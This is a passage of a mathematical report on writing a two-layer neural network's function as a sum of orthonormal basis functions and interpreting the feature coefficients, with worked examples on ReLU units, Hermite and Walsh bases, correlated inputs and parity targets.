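# Expanding a Neural Network's Function in an Orthonormal Basis, and What the Feature Coefficients Reveal

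## What does it mean to write a network's function as a sum of orthonormal functions?

A trained neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers as input and returns a number. It is usually described by its weights, but it can also be written as a sum of simpler functions, much as a periodic signal can be written as a Fourier series, a sum of sines and cosines. Each simpler function in the sum is multiplied by a number called a feature coefficient, which measures how much of that function the network's output contains.

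The weights of even a small network are hard to read, and they are not unique. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. The coefficients depend only on the function. Mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse engineer trained networks, has found recognisable algorithms inside some of them, but it has no theoretical framework that formally defines a feature or predicts when one will emerge, as Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alternating Gradient Flows*. An expansion defines the features as the simple functions the analyst has chosen, and the amount of each can be calculated.

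In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025), four physicists at Oxford built a theory of trained two-layer networks around these coefficients. They interpret each coefficient as a measure of "how strongly the average neuron aligns with a certain basis function", and the following sections examine that interpretation.

### The two-layer network

The network has one layer of hidden neurons, or hidden units, between its inputs and its single output. Its formula is

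f(x) = N^(−γ) Σ_i a_i φ(w_i · x),

where the sum runs over the hidden units, i = 1 to N.

The input x is a list of d numbers. Hidden unit i has a list of d input weights, w_i. It multiplies each input by the matching weight and adds up the results to get the dot product w_i · x. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, called the activation function, to get the unit's activation, φ(w_i · x). A common choice for φ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output weight a_i sets how much the activation adds to or subtracts from the output. Without φ, the formula would reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs, however many hidden units there were.

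The factor N^(−γ) keeps the output from growing too large as the network gets wider. Before training, Göring and colleagues draw all the weights independently from Gaussian distributions with mean zero and variance σ_w²/d for each input weight and σ_a² for each output weight. A sum of N independent random terms with mean zero typically has a size of order √N, so γ = 1/2 gives an untrained network an output of roughly the same size at any width. This is called NTK scaling, after the "neural tangent kernel". With γ = 1, the output is an average over hidden units, and an untrained wide network has an output close to zero. This is called mean-field scaling, a confusing name because mean-field theory (the approximation in the paper's title) is something else and works with either value of γ.

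### Functions as vectors

Suppose the input consists of n bits, each equal to +1 or −1. There are then 2^n possible inputs, and a function of them is a list of 2^n output values. O'Donnell (2021), in a textbook on functions of bits, stacks these values into a column and treats the function as a vector. Adding two functions adds their columns. O'Donnell takes the dot product of two columns, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and divides it by 2^n to get an average over all inputs.

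That average treats every input as equally likely. For other kinds of data, the mean has to follow the input distribution q, the probability distribution from which the network's inputs come. The inner product of two functions f and g is then

⟨f, g⟩ = E[f(x) g(x)],

where E stands for the mean over inputs x drawn from q. The vocabulary of geometry carries over from here. The squared length of a function is ⟨f, f⟩, its mean square output. The squared distance between two functions is the mean squared error between them. Two functions are orthogonal, the analogue of perpendicular, when their product averages to zero. If both functions only ever output +1 or −1, the inner product equals the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree, so orthogonal functions of this type agree on exactly half of the inputs, weighted by q.

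These lengths are defined only if the mean square output is finite. Functions that meet this condition are called "square-integrable", and the condition is mild. Every function on a finite set of inputs meets it. So does every ReLU network of the form above if its inputs have finite variance, because its output grows at most linearly with the size of the input.

All of this geometry depends on q. An input that q never produces has no effect on any inner product, so two networks that differ only on such inputs count as the same vector.

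### The basis and the coefficients

An orthonormal basis is a set of functions χ_A, with A as a label that tells them apart, that meets two conditions. Each function has mean square 1 and each pair has mean product 0:

⟨χ_A, χ_B⟩ = 1 if A = B, and 0 otherwise.

The set must also be complete, which means that weighted sums of its members make up every square-integrable function. The network then has an expansion

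f(x) = Σ_A m_A χ_A(x),

and the numbers m_A are its feature coefficients. Finding one of them takes a single step. Multiply both sides by one basis function χ_B and take the mean over inputs. On the right, every term with A ≠ B averages to zero and the term with A = B leaves m_B. Hence

m_A = E[f(x) χ_A(x)].

The coefficient of a basis function χ_A is the mean, over inputs, of the network's output f times χ_A. It is positive if the output tends to be high where χ_A is high, negative if the output tends to be low there, and zero if there is no such relation on average. Because the basis functions are orthogonal, each coefficient can be computed from f and χ_A alone, without knowing the others. If the functions overlapped, as correlated variables do in an ordinary regression, adding or removing one would change the coefficients of the others.

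When a basis is infinite, the expansion equals f in the slightly weaker sense that the mean squared error between the sum and f shrinks to zero as we add more terms. A given q has many orthonormal bases, and the choice of basis greatly affects how readable the coefficients are.

Göring and colleagues define m_A for an average network. Their training procedure adds random noise to every step, so the weights keep varying over a distribution instead of settling on one set. Their f is the mean output over that distribution. The same formula applies to the output of one trained network, and the coefficient of the mean output is the average of the individual networks' coefficients.

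### Two consequences

The mean square output is the sum of the squared coefficients. To see this, write f twice as a sum and multiply out:

E[f(x)²] = Σ_A Σ_B m_A m_B E[χ_A(x) χ_B(x)] = Σ_A m_A².

The terms with A ≠ B vanish, as before. This is Parseval's theorem, which extends Pythagoras's theorem to more dimensions. If the mean square output is 1, then m_A² is the share of the mean square output that comes from χ_A, and at most 100 coefficients can have an absolute value of 0.1 or more, even if the basis has billions of members. When the basis includes the constant function 1, its coefficient is the mean output, and the squares of the other coefficients add up to the variance. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012) shows this for functions of bits.

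The error splits in the same way. Let y(x) be the target, the function that the network is supposed to compute, with coefficients y_A = E[y(x) χ_A(x)]. The difference y − f is a function too, and its coefficients are y_A − m_A. Parseval's theorem then gives

E[(y(x) − f(x))²] = Σ_A (y_A − m_A)².

Because the basis functions are orthonormal, the mean squared error has one term for each of them and no cross terms, so an error in one coefficient cannot offset an error in another. The best approximation of f using only a few of the basis functions therefore keeps their original coefficients. Its error is the sum of the squares of the omitted coefficients, and changing any of the kept coefficients increases it.

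The split is especially simple when the target is itself one member of the basis, χ_S, as in the main experiments of Göring and colleagues. The target's coefficients are then 1 on χ_S and 0 on everything else, and the error is

(1 − m_S)² + Σ_{A≠S} m_A².

The first part is the missing portion of the target. The rest is output that has nothing to do with the target, and by Parseval's theorem it equals the mean square output minus m_S², so there is no need to compute the other coefficients one by one. A network with m_S = 0.8 and a mean square output of 0.7, for instance, has an error of 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10, and the larger part of it comes from functions that should not be there at all. (Göring and colleagues put a factor of 1/2 in front of their test error, which would make it 0.05.)

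### The smallest example

Suppose a network takes two independent input bits, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. It has one hidden unit with ReLU activation, and its two input weights and output weight are all 1. Since N = 1, the scale factor is also 1, and the network's function is ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
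| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |

For these inputs, the four functions 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ form an orthonormal basis. Each squares to 1 on every input. The product of any two different ones is x₁, x₂ or x₁x₂ (for example, x₁ times x₁x₂ is x₂). Each of these is +1 on two rows of the table and −1 on the other two, so it averages to zero. Four orthonormal functions are enough to form a basis because a function on four inputs is a vector with four entries.

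The network outputs 2 on the first row and 0 elsewhere. All four basis functions equal +1 on the first row. Every coefficient is therefore the same average, (2 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1/2, and

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 1/2 + x₁/2 + x₂/2 + x₁x₂/2.

Substituting the second row gives 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, which matches the output for that row. The squared coefficients sum to 4 × 1/4 = 1, which equals the mean square output, (4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1, in agreement with Parseval's theorem.

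Before the ReLU, the unit computes x₁ + x₂, whose coefficients are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The ReLU introduces a constant and the product of the two bits, x₁x₂, neither of which is in the original sum.

O'Donnell works through a close relative of this function, the maximum of two bits. It outputs −1 when both bits are −1 and +1 otherwise, and its coefficients are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2. The squared coefficients are the same as the network's, so they can't distinguish the two functions, which differ only in the sign of the x₁x₂ coefficient. Those two coefficients are 1 apart, so by the error split the mean squared error between the functions is 1² = 1. Direct calculation gives the same result, since the network's outputs 2, 0, 0, 0 and the maximum's outputs 1, 1, 1, −1 differ by 1 in absolute value on each row.

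Now suppose the task is to compute x₁x₂. The network's coefficient on x₁x₂ is 1/2 instead of 1, which contributes (1 − 1/2)² = 1/4 to the error. The three unwanted terms add 1/4 each, so the total is 1, the same as for a network that always outputs zero. Halving the output weight changes every coefficient to 1/4 and lowers the error to 9/16 + 3/16 = 3/4, the lowest that any output weight can achieve. This hidden unit always produces the product together with equal amounts of three other functions, so a network that solves the task needs more units to cancel them.

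### Another meaning of "feature"

Here a feature is a basis function, a fixed function of the input that exists whether or not any network computes it. Much of the interpretability literature uses the word differently. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a feature is roughly an interpretable property of the input, such as a curve in an image or the gender of a word, which a network represents as a direction in its activation space. That space has one axis per neuron, so a layer's activations on one input are a point in it. Elhage and colleagues found the term hard to define satisfactorily, and considered three definitions without firmly committing to any. Researchers have to discover these features by studying the network, whereas a basis is fixed before the network is trained.

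"Orthogonal" also means something different for functions than for directions. Two directions in activation space are orthogonal if they are at right angles. Elhage and colleagues show that a small network can store more features than it has neurons by using nearly orthogonal directions. Two basis functions are orthogonal if their product averages to zero over the inputs. For example, the axes of two hidden units are always at right angles, but two ReLU units are orthogonal as functions only if they are practically never active on the same input, because their activations are never negative.

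The two notions are connected because the activation along any direction depends on the input, so it is a function with its own expansion. For example, the output of the two-layer network is, up to the scale factor, the activation along the direction whose entries are the output weights a_1, …, a_N. The feature coefficients m_A describe only that direction, which is one of many in the hidden layer.

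## Which basis goes with which input distribution?

The functions 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ form an orthonormal basis for two fair, independent bits, but not for biased or correlated ones. Each input distribution q needs its own basis. A few simple distributions have a standard basis, but most real data has no obvious one, so two analysts can choose different bases and get different coefficients from the same network.

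### Four standard pairings

For n independent bits that each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, the standard basis consists of the Walsh functions, or parities. There is one for every subset S of the bits:

χ_S(x) = Π_{i∈S} x_i,

and the empty subset gives the constant 1. To see that two different Walsh functions are orthogonal, multiply them. A bit in both subsets appears twice and drops out, because its square is 1. The bits in only one of the subsets remain, and there is at least one of them. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a single leftover bit is enough to make the average zero, because it has mean zero and is independent of the others. There are 2^n subsets and 2^n possible inputs, so the basis is complete. The number of bits in S is the degree of χ_S.

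If the input is one number with a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1), the standard basis consists of the normalised Hermite polynomials:

h₀ = 1, h₁ = x, h₂ = (x² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (x³ − 3x)/√6, …

Integrating by parts k times gives an identity for the coefficients of any smooth function f, which the online tutorial *Hermite Polynomials and Applications in ML* derives:

E[f(x) h_k(x)] = E[f^(k)(x)] / √(k!),

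where f^(k) is the kth derivative of f. If f is a polynomial of degree lower than k, its kth derivative is zero. Hence h_k is orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree, including all the earlier Hermite polynomials. For d independent standard Gaussian inputs, the basis consists of products with one Hermite polynomial per input, such as h₂(x₁)h₁(x₃).

Some tasks use integers modulo p, which wrap around after p − 1 as the hours do on a clock. If p is odd and all p integers are equally likely, the Fourier modes form an orthonormal basis. They are the constant 1 and the waves

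√2 cos(2πkx/p) and √2 sin(2πkx/p), for k = 1, …, (p − 1)/2.

The product of two different modes is a sum of waves with nonzero frequency. Each wave's values are the coordinates of evenly spaced points on a circle, so they average to zero. When the input is a pair of integers x and y, each basis function is the product of a mode in x and a mode in y. The wave √2 cos(2πk(x + y)/p) has only two nonzero coefficients in this basis, 1/√2 on the product of the cosines and −1/√2 on the product of the sines.

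Multiplying one-variable bases in this way works whenever the inputs are independent, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. The coordinates of a point on a sphere are not independent, since their squares sum to a constant. For inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere in d dimensions, the standard basis is the spherical harmonics. A spherical harmonic of degree ℓ is the restriction to the sphere of a polynomial whose terms all have total degree ℓ and whose second derivatives ∂²/∂x_i² sum to zero. Examples of degree 2 are x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂². On a circle, the spherical harmonics are the sines and cosines of a Fourier series.

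Spherical harmonics of different degrees are orthogonal because of the Laplace–Beltrami operator Δ, the sphere's version of the sum of second derivatives. Applying Δ to a spherical harmonic of degree ℓ multiplies it by −ℓ(ℓ + d − 2). Δ is also symmetric, so ⟨Δf, g⟩ = ⟨f, Δg⟩. If f and g are spherical harmonics of different degrees, the two sides are different multiples of ⟨f, g⟩, so ⟨f, g⟩ must be zero.

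This argument separates the degrees but does not determine a basis within each one. The counting formula in *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (2026) gives 54 independent harmonics of degree 2 in ten dimensions. Rotating the sphere mixes them, and *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (2026) notes that no smaller subspace within a degree is preserved by every rotation. Individual coefficients therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, but the sum of the squared coefficients for a whole degree is the same for any choice.

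The Gaussian and spherical bases are closely related, because a standard Gaussian vector has a uniformly distributed direction and an independent length. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) uses this fact to write Hermite polynomials in terms of functions of the length and functions of the direction. For example,

x₁² − 1 = (x₁² − |x|²/d) + (|x|²/d − 1).

The first bracket is a spherical harmonic times the squared length, and the second depends on the length alone. In high dimensions |x|²/d is nearly always close to 1, so the second bracket almost vanishes.

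### ReLU in the Hermite basis

If a hidden unit receives standard Gaussian inputs x and its input weight vector w has length 1, then z = w · x is also standard Gaussian. The Hermite identity then gives the coefficients of ReLU(z) almost immediately.

- The coefficient on h₀ is the mean of ReLU(z), which is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.
- The first derivative of ReLU is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z. Its mean, and so the coefficient on h₁, is 0.5.
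- The second derivative is a spike of area 1 at z = 0. Its mean is the Gaussian density at zero, again 0.399, and dividing by √2 gives a coefficient of 0.282 on h₂.

The mean square of ReLU(z) is 0.5, because z² has mean 1 and half of that comes from positive z. The squares of the three coefficients are 0.159, 0.250 and 0.080, which add up to 0.489, so the constant, linear and quadratic terms account for about 98% of the mean square.

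The remaining 2% is spread over infinitely many terms. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) gives the whole sequence of coefficients. They are zero at odd degrees from 3 upwards. At even degrees k, they alternate in sign and shrink in proportion to k^(−5/4). The degree-4 coefficient is −0.081.

The three-term approximation is good only where the Gaussian has most of its probability. The approximation is about 0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z², which at z = 5 gives roughly 7.7 instead of 5. This hardly affects the mean squared error, because a standard Gaussian almost never produces such a value.

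Published coefficients also depend on whether the Hermite polynomials are normalised. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) uses normalised polynomials, as this report does. The table in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) omits the factor 1/√(k!) from the polynomials, so its entry for degree 2 is 0.399.

### Changing the distribution changes the coefficients

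If z has mean 1 instead of 0, the Hermite basis becomes h_k(z − 1). *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives formulas for a Gaussian of any mean and variance. With these formulas, the first three normalised coefficients of ReLU are 1.083, 0.841 and 0.171. The linear term's share of the variance rises from 73% to 94%, even though the hidden unit is the same, because only 16% of its inputs now fall on the flat side of ReLU, down from 50%.

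Bits show the effect even more clearly. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are still independent, but each is +1 with probability 0.75 and so has mean 0.5. Its standard deviation is √(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.866. The orthonormal basis for biased bits, as given in *Quantum Advantage in Non-Interactive Source Simulation* (2024), uses standardised bits:

z_i = (x_i − 0.5)/0.866,

and its four members are 1, z₁, z₂ and z₁z₂. Substituting x_i = 0.5 + 0.866 z_i into the function x₁x₂ gives

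x₁x₂ = 0.25 + 0.433 z₁ + 0.433 z₂ + 0.75 z₁z₂.

The squared coefficients add up to 1, the function's mean square. Under biased bits, the pair term accounts for only 56% of this total, whereas under uniform bits it is the only term, with a coefficient of 1.

The single-bit terms reflect a real correlation. Since x₂ is usually +1, x₁x₂ usually equals x₁, so a function that ignores x₂ can still often be right. With fair bits, it could do no better than chance. The claim that a network has learned an interaction between two inputs is therefore incomplete without the input distribution.

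The old basis gives misleading coefficients on the new distribution. Under the biased bits, the means of x₁x₂ multiplied by 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their squares sum to 1.56, although the function's mean square is 1, because the four Walsh functions are not orthogonal under this distribution and some of the function is counted more than once.

### What goes wrong when inputs are correlated

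Standardising each input restores orthonormality only if the inputs are independent. For example, if two fair ±1 bits agree 80% of the time, then E[x₁x₂] = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so x₁ and x₂ are not orthogonal, and neither are 1 and x₁x₂.

The usual remedy is the Gram–Schmidt procedure. It goes through a list of functions, subtracts from each one the part that earlier functions already cover, and rescales the remainder to mean square 1. Starting with x₁, it turns x₂ into u = (x₂ − 0.6x₁)/0.8. The function x₁ + x₂ then has the expansion

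x₁ + x₂ = 1.6 x₁ + 0.8 u,

which suggests that it depends mostly on x₁. Starting with x₂ instead reverses the roles and suggests that it depends mostly on x₂. Yet the function treats the two bits identically. The normalised sum and difference of the bits are orthonormal as well, and in that basis x₁ + x₂ has a single nonzero coefficient, 1.79. The distribution q alone gives no reason to prefer any of these bases.

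For Gaussian inputs too, products of ordinary Hermite polynomials are orthonormal only if the inputs are independent or a linear transformation has first removed their correlations. *Hermite Polynomials and Applications in ML* builds a basis for two correlated Gaussians by keeping x₁ and replacing x₂ with x₂ minus its predicted value given x₁.

In *Learning DNF through Generalized Fourier Representations*, Heidari and Khardon (2025) extend the idea to any number of dependent bits. They describe q with a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows to each bit from its "parents", the bits its probabilities depend on. They subtract from each bit its mean given its parents, then divide by its standard deviation given its parents. Products of these functions form an orthonormal basis. For the two bits above, an arrow from x₁ to x₂ gives the basis 1, x₁, u and x₁u, and an arrow the other way gives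 a different basis for the same distribution.

In such a basis, unlike the Walsh basis, a function of a few bits can have nonzero coefficients on basis functions that involve many other bits, which makes the coefficients harder to read. For example, the function x₂ does not involve x₁, but in the basis that starts with x₁ it becomes 0.6x₁ + 0.8u. Heidari and Khardon prove that for some distributions, the absolute values of the coefficients of a function of one bit add up to an exponentially large number.

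### Giving up orthogonality

An alternative is to keep each term tied to specific variables and accept that some terms may not be orthogonal. The Hoeffding decomposition, or functional ANOVA, writes f as a sum of components f_S, one for each subset S of the inputs, where f_S depends only on the inputs in S. For independent inputs the components are mutually orthogonal, and for uniform bits each one is a Walsh function times its coefficient. For dependent inputs, statisticians use a weaker condition called hierarchical orthogonality, which requires f_S to be orthogonal to every function of a proper subset of the inputs in S. This keeps single-input effects out of the component for a pair, but the components for x₁ and x₂ may not be orthogonal to each other.

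Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, found an explicit set of functions with this property for dependent bits:

ψ_S(x) = χ_S(x) / (2^|S| p_S(x_S)),

where |S| is the number of bits in S and p_S(x_S) is the probability of their observed values. For the correlated pair, ψ is x₁ for the first bit and x₂ for the second. For both together it is 0.625 when the bits agree and −2.5 when they disagree, which averages to 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0. The function x₁ + x₂ now gets equal coefficients:

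| Functions in the expansion | Nonzero coefficients of x₁ + x₂ | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Gram–Schmidt, x₁ first | 1.6 on x₁, 0.8 on the rest of x₂ | 3.2 |
| Gram–Schmidt, x₂ first | 1.6 on x₂, 0.8 on the rest of x₁ | 3.2 |
| Normalised sum and difference | 1.79 on the sum | 3.2 |
| Hierarchically orthogonal functions | 1 on x₁, 1 on x₂ | 2 |

The mean square of x₁ + x₂ is 3.2, but the squared coefficients sum to 2, so Parseval's theorem fails in the last row. The missing 1.2 comes from the overlap between x₁ and x₂ and can't be assigned to either one alone. The coefficients are also harder to compute, because the analyst has to solve for all of them together instead of finding each with a single average.

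*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) extends the same approach to dependent categorical inputs. For continuous inputs, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues build a basis in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) by dividing products of polynomials by the probability density of the variables involved. They prove that this is a Riesz basis, meaning that every square-integrable function has exactly one expansion and that the function's mean square lies within fixed factors of the sum of squared coefficients. (For an orthonormal basis, both factors are 1.) Their proof requires inputs in a bounded box with a density that stays between two positive constants, which excludes Gaussians. In practice the densities are usually unknown, and *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still describes computing the decomposition for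 dependent inputs as a difficult, open problem.

A more basic difficulty is that a function's coefficients are not unique when some inputs never occur. If three bits encode a choice among three categories, exactly one bit is on, so only three of the eight combinations ever appear. Functions of these bits then form a three-dimensional space, but there are eight functions ψ_S, so many lists of coefficients describe the same function. Ferrere and colleagues (2025) write that no canonical choice exists, and they select one list by regression with a penalty that favours small and sparse coefficients.

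The results can still be useful. For neural networks trained on four data sets with 13 to 233 bits, the method reproduced between 66% and 93% of the variance of the networks' outputs using only single bits and pairs, or single bits alone for the 233-bit data set. But the coefficients depend on the penalty as well as on the network and q.

### Bases from a kernel

A kernel is a symmetric function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Together with q, it defines an operation that replaces f(x) with the mean of K(x, x′)f(x′) over inputs x′ drawn from q. An eigenfunction is a function that this operation only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. Eigenfunctions with different eigenvalues are orthogonal under q, even for correlated inputs, for the same reason as spherical harmonics of different degrees. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*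 (2025) describes eigenfunctions as principal components. The kernel maps the data into a high-dimensional space, and each eigenfunction is a rescaled projection onto one of the main directions of variation there.

A kernel thus resolves the ambiguity by adding information that q lacks. With K(x, x′) = x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, the correlated bits have the normalised sum and difference as eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. Multiplying the x₁x₁′ term by four changes the leading eigenfunction, which then puts more than five times as much weight on x₁ as on x₂. Both kernels assign eigenvalue zero to the constant and to the centred product x₁x₂ − 0.6, so neither distinguishes between them.

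If inputs are distributed uniformly on a sphere and the kernel depends only on the dot product x · x′, the kernel's eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, as *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) shows. In the limit of infinite width, an untrained two-layer network with Gaussian weights has such a kernel, the mean of φ(w · x)φ(w · x′) over its hidden units.

For Gaussian inputs with unequal variances, the kernel's exact eigenfunctions have no known formula in general. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* proposes approximating them with products of Hermite polynomials along the principal directions of the data, and finds that the approximation is often close for synthetic and real data sets. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) relies on the weaker conjecture that the error can be predicted as if the Hermite products were the kernel's eigenfunctions.

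### Bases from the trained network

Training changes the input weights, and with them the kernel. In *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026) define a network's "learned features" as the eigenfunctions of the new kernel with the largest eigenvalues. This kernel is the average of φ(w · x)φ(w · x′) over the trained distribution of input weights. Rescaled to mean square 1, the learned features are orthonormal under q. A network counts as having learned features only if its kernel changed during training, a small number of the new eigenfunctions capture nearly all of the target, and the output weights make use of those eigenfunctions.

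They prove that this happens for wide two-layer networks under a particular noisy training procedure, with Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on one or a few hidden directions. Suppose the target depends on one direction in d dimensions and its lowest nonconstant Hermite term has degree k. With P noisy training examples, regression with the untrained network's kernel has error of order at least d^k/P, while the trained network's error is of order d/P, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the target uses the same activation function as the network, and Shang and colleagues give counterexamples for targets that do not.

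Optimisation can also produce a basis directly. Kamkari, Nabizadeh and Solomon (2026), in *Learning Orthonormal Bases for Function Spaces*, start with a Fourier basis and gradually rotate it in function space. A neural network controls the rotation. The functions stay orthonormal because rotations preserve inner products. To find the eigenfunctions of an operator, the method adjusts the rotation to maximise a weighted sum, which is larger when functions with large eigenvalues come earlier in the list.

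In one experiment, Kamkari and colleagues studied a classifier that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points in the plane. At four stages of training, they computed eigenfunctions of its neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output on another. Their leading eigenfunctions had the same overall shape as those from a standard solver on a grid, but showed finer detail near the boundary between the groups. The grid solver did slightly better on eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues. All their experiments used functions of one or two coordinates, and they report that long rotations are slow and difficult to train.

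### Readable or compact?

An adapted basis can shorten the list of coefficients by moving the complexity into the basis functions. On two fair bits, the one-unit network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has four Walsh coefficients of 1/2. The only eigenfunction of its own kernel with a nonzero eigenvalue is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) itself, so in that basis the network has a single nonzero coefficient, equal to 1. No expansion can be shorter, but this one only restates the function. To learn what the function contains, one still has to expand the eigenfunction in Walsh functions.

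Shang and colleagues acknowledge that finding out what learned features mean requires a separate analysis for each kind of problem. Adapted bases also make comparisons difficult. If the basis comes from the trained network, the leading function may differ between two networks, or between two points in one network's training, so a coefficient of 0.8 on it may not mean the same thing in each case.

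A fixed basis avoids both problems, but it can turn a simple function into a long list of coefficients. For example, a single ReLU unit has infinitely many nonzero Hermite coefficients. A fixed basis is therefore most informative when the inputs are close to independent and the task is simple in that basis. When those conditions fail, the two kinds of basis can be used together. The eigenvalues indicate how many functions matter, and expanding the leading eigenfunctions in a fixed basis helps to identify them. In the parity experiments of Göring and colleagues, the readable basis was also the most compact one for the target, so they did not have to choose between readability and compactness.

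## Why does a coefficient measure the alignment of the average hidden unit?

A feature coefficient is a property of the network's output, but Göring and colleagues interpret it as describing the hidden units. The two are connected because the output is a weighted sum of the units' activations, and a coefficient is computed by taking a mean over inputs, which is a linear operation. Each coefficient of the output is therefore the same weighted sum of the units' own coefficients.

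### From the output to the units

Substituting the formula for a two-layer network into m_A = E[f(x) χ_A(x)] gives

m_A = E[N^(−γ) Σ_i a_i φ(w_i · x) χ_A(x)].

The scale factor and the output weights do not depend on the input, so they can move outside the mean:

m_A = N^(−γ) Σ_i a_i E[φ(w_i · x) χ_A(x)].

The mean that remains involves only one hidden unit. It is the unit's overlap with χ_A:

J_A(w) = E[φ(w · x) χ_A(x)].

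The overlap is the coefficient of χ_A in the expansion of that unit's activation. Since a sum over N units is N times their average,

m_A = N^(1−γ) × (1/N) Σ_i a_i J_A(w_i).

With mean-field scaling (γ = 1), the coefficient is the average of a_i J_A(w_i). With NTK scaling (γ = 1/2), it is √N times that average. In a network with 512 hidden units, √N is about 22.6, so an average of only 0.044 produces a coefficient of 1.

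This identity is exact for any number of units, any activation function and any weights, trained or random, and the basis functions need not be orthogonal. Mean-field theory uses the same formula but replaces the average over the N actual units with an expectation over a single distribution of weights, and the approximation lies in the choice of that distribution. Göring and colleagues write the mean-field version as m_A = N^(1−γ)⟨a J_A(w)⟩.

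### Alignment and size

"Alignment" suggests an angle, but a_i J_A(w_i) also depends on how large the unit's activations are. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the two. It limits the inner product of two functions to the product of their lengths, and χ_A has length 1, so

J_A(w)² ≤ M(w), where M(w) = E[φ(w · x)²]

is the unit's mean square activation. The ratio

R_A(w) = J_A(w)² / M(w)

therefore lies between 0 and 1. By Parseval's theorem, the values of R_A for all the basis functions add up to 1, so R_A is the share of the unit's mean square activation that lies on χ_A. It is also the squared cosine of the angle between the unit's activation and χ_A, when both are treated as vectors.

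Each term of the average then splits into a size and an alignment:

a_i J_A(w_i) = ± |a_i| √M(w_i) × √R_A(w_i).

Up to a scale factor, |a_i| √M(w_i) is the root mean square of what the unit adds to the output. The unit's contribution to m_A is positive if a_i and J_A(w_i) have the same sign. So m_A is an average of the units' alignments, weighted by the size of what each unit adds to the output. A unit with a large activation and a weak alignment can therefore contribute as much as one with a small activation and a strong alignment.

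The average has to include the output weight for two reasons. First, the overlap J_A alone depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a ReLU unit's input weights and halving its output weight doubles J_A, but leaves the network's function and the product a_i J_A(w_i) unchanged. Second, units can cancel. Two units with the same input weights but opposite output weights, +1 and −1, may both overlap strongly with χ_A, but together they add nothing to the output.

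### One ReLU unit and a parity

Suppose the inputs are fair, independent bits and the target is the parity of k of them, χ_S. Consider a ReLU unit with a weight of 1 on each of these k bits and 0 on all the others. If r of the k bits are −1, then w · x = k − 2r and the parity is (−1)^r. There are C(k, r) ways to choose which r bits are −1, out of 2^k combinations, and ReLU keeps only those with r < k/2. Hence, as Göring and colleagues show,

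J_S = 2^(−k) Σ_{r<k/2} C(k, r) (k − 2r) (−1)^r,

M = 2^(−k) Σ_{r<k/2} C(k, r) (k − 2r)².

For k = 4, five of the 16 combinations activate the unit. When all four bits are +1, the activation is 4 and the parity is +1. In the four combinations with exactly one −1, the activation is 2 and the parity is −1. The overlap is therefore (4 − 4 × 2)/16 = −1/4. The mean square activation is (16 + 4 × 4)/16 = 2, and R is (1/16)/2 = 1/32.

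| Bits in the parity (k) | Overlap J_S | Mean square activation M | Share on the target R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3/2 | 0 |
| 4 | −1/4 | 2 | 1/32 |
| 5 | 0 | 5/2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3/16 | 3 | 3/256 |

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes J_S and M but not R. According to Göring and colleagues, no other choice of weights gives a higher R, so a four-bit parity can account for at most about 3% of a single ReLU unit's mean square activation.

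*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows that for even k the squared overlap shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The mean square activation is k/2, so the share R shrinks roughly as 1/k².

At k = 4 the overlap is negative. The unit's activation is highest on an input with parity +1, but its activations on the four inputs with parity −1 add up to more. Such a unit helps build the parity only if its output weight is negative.

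### Why the odd parities give zero

The zeros in the table do not come from the choice of equal weights. For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z and ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|. Adding these two equations and halving the result gives

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

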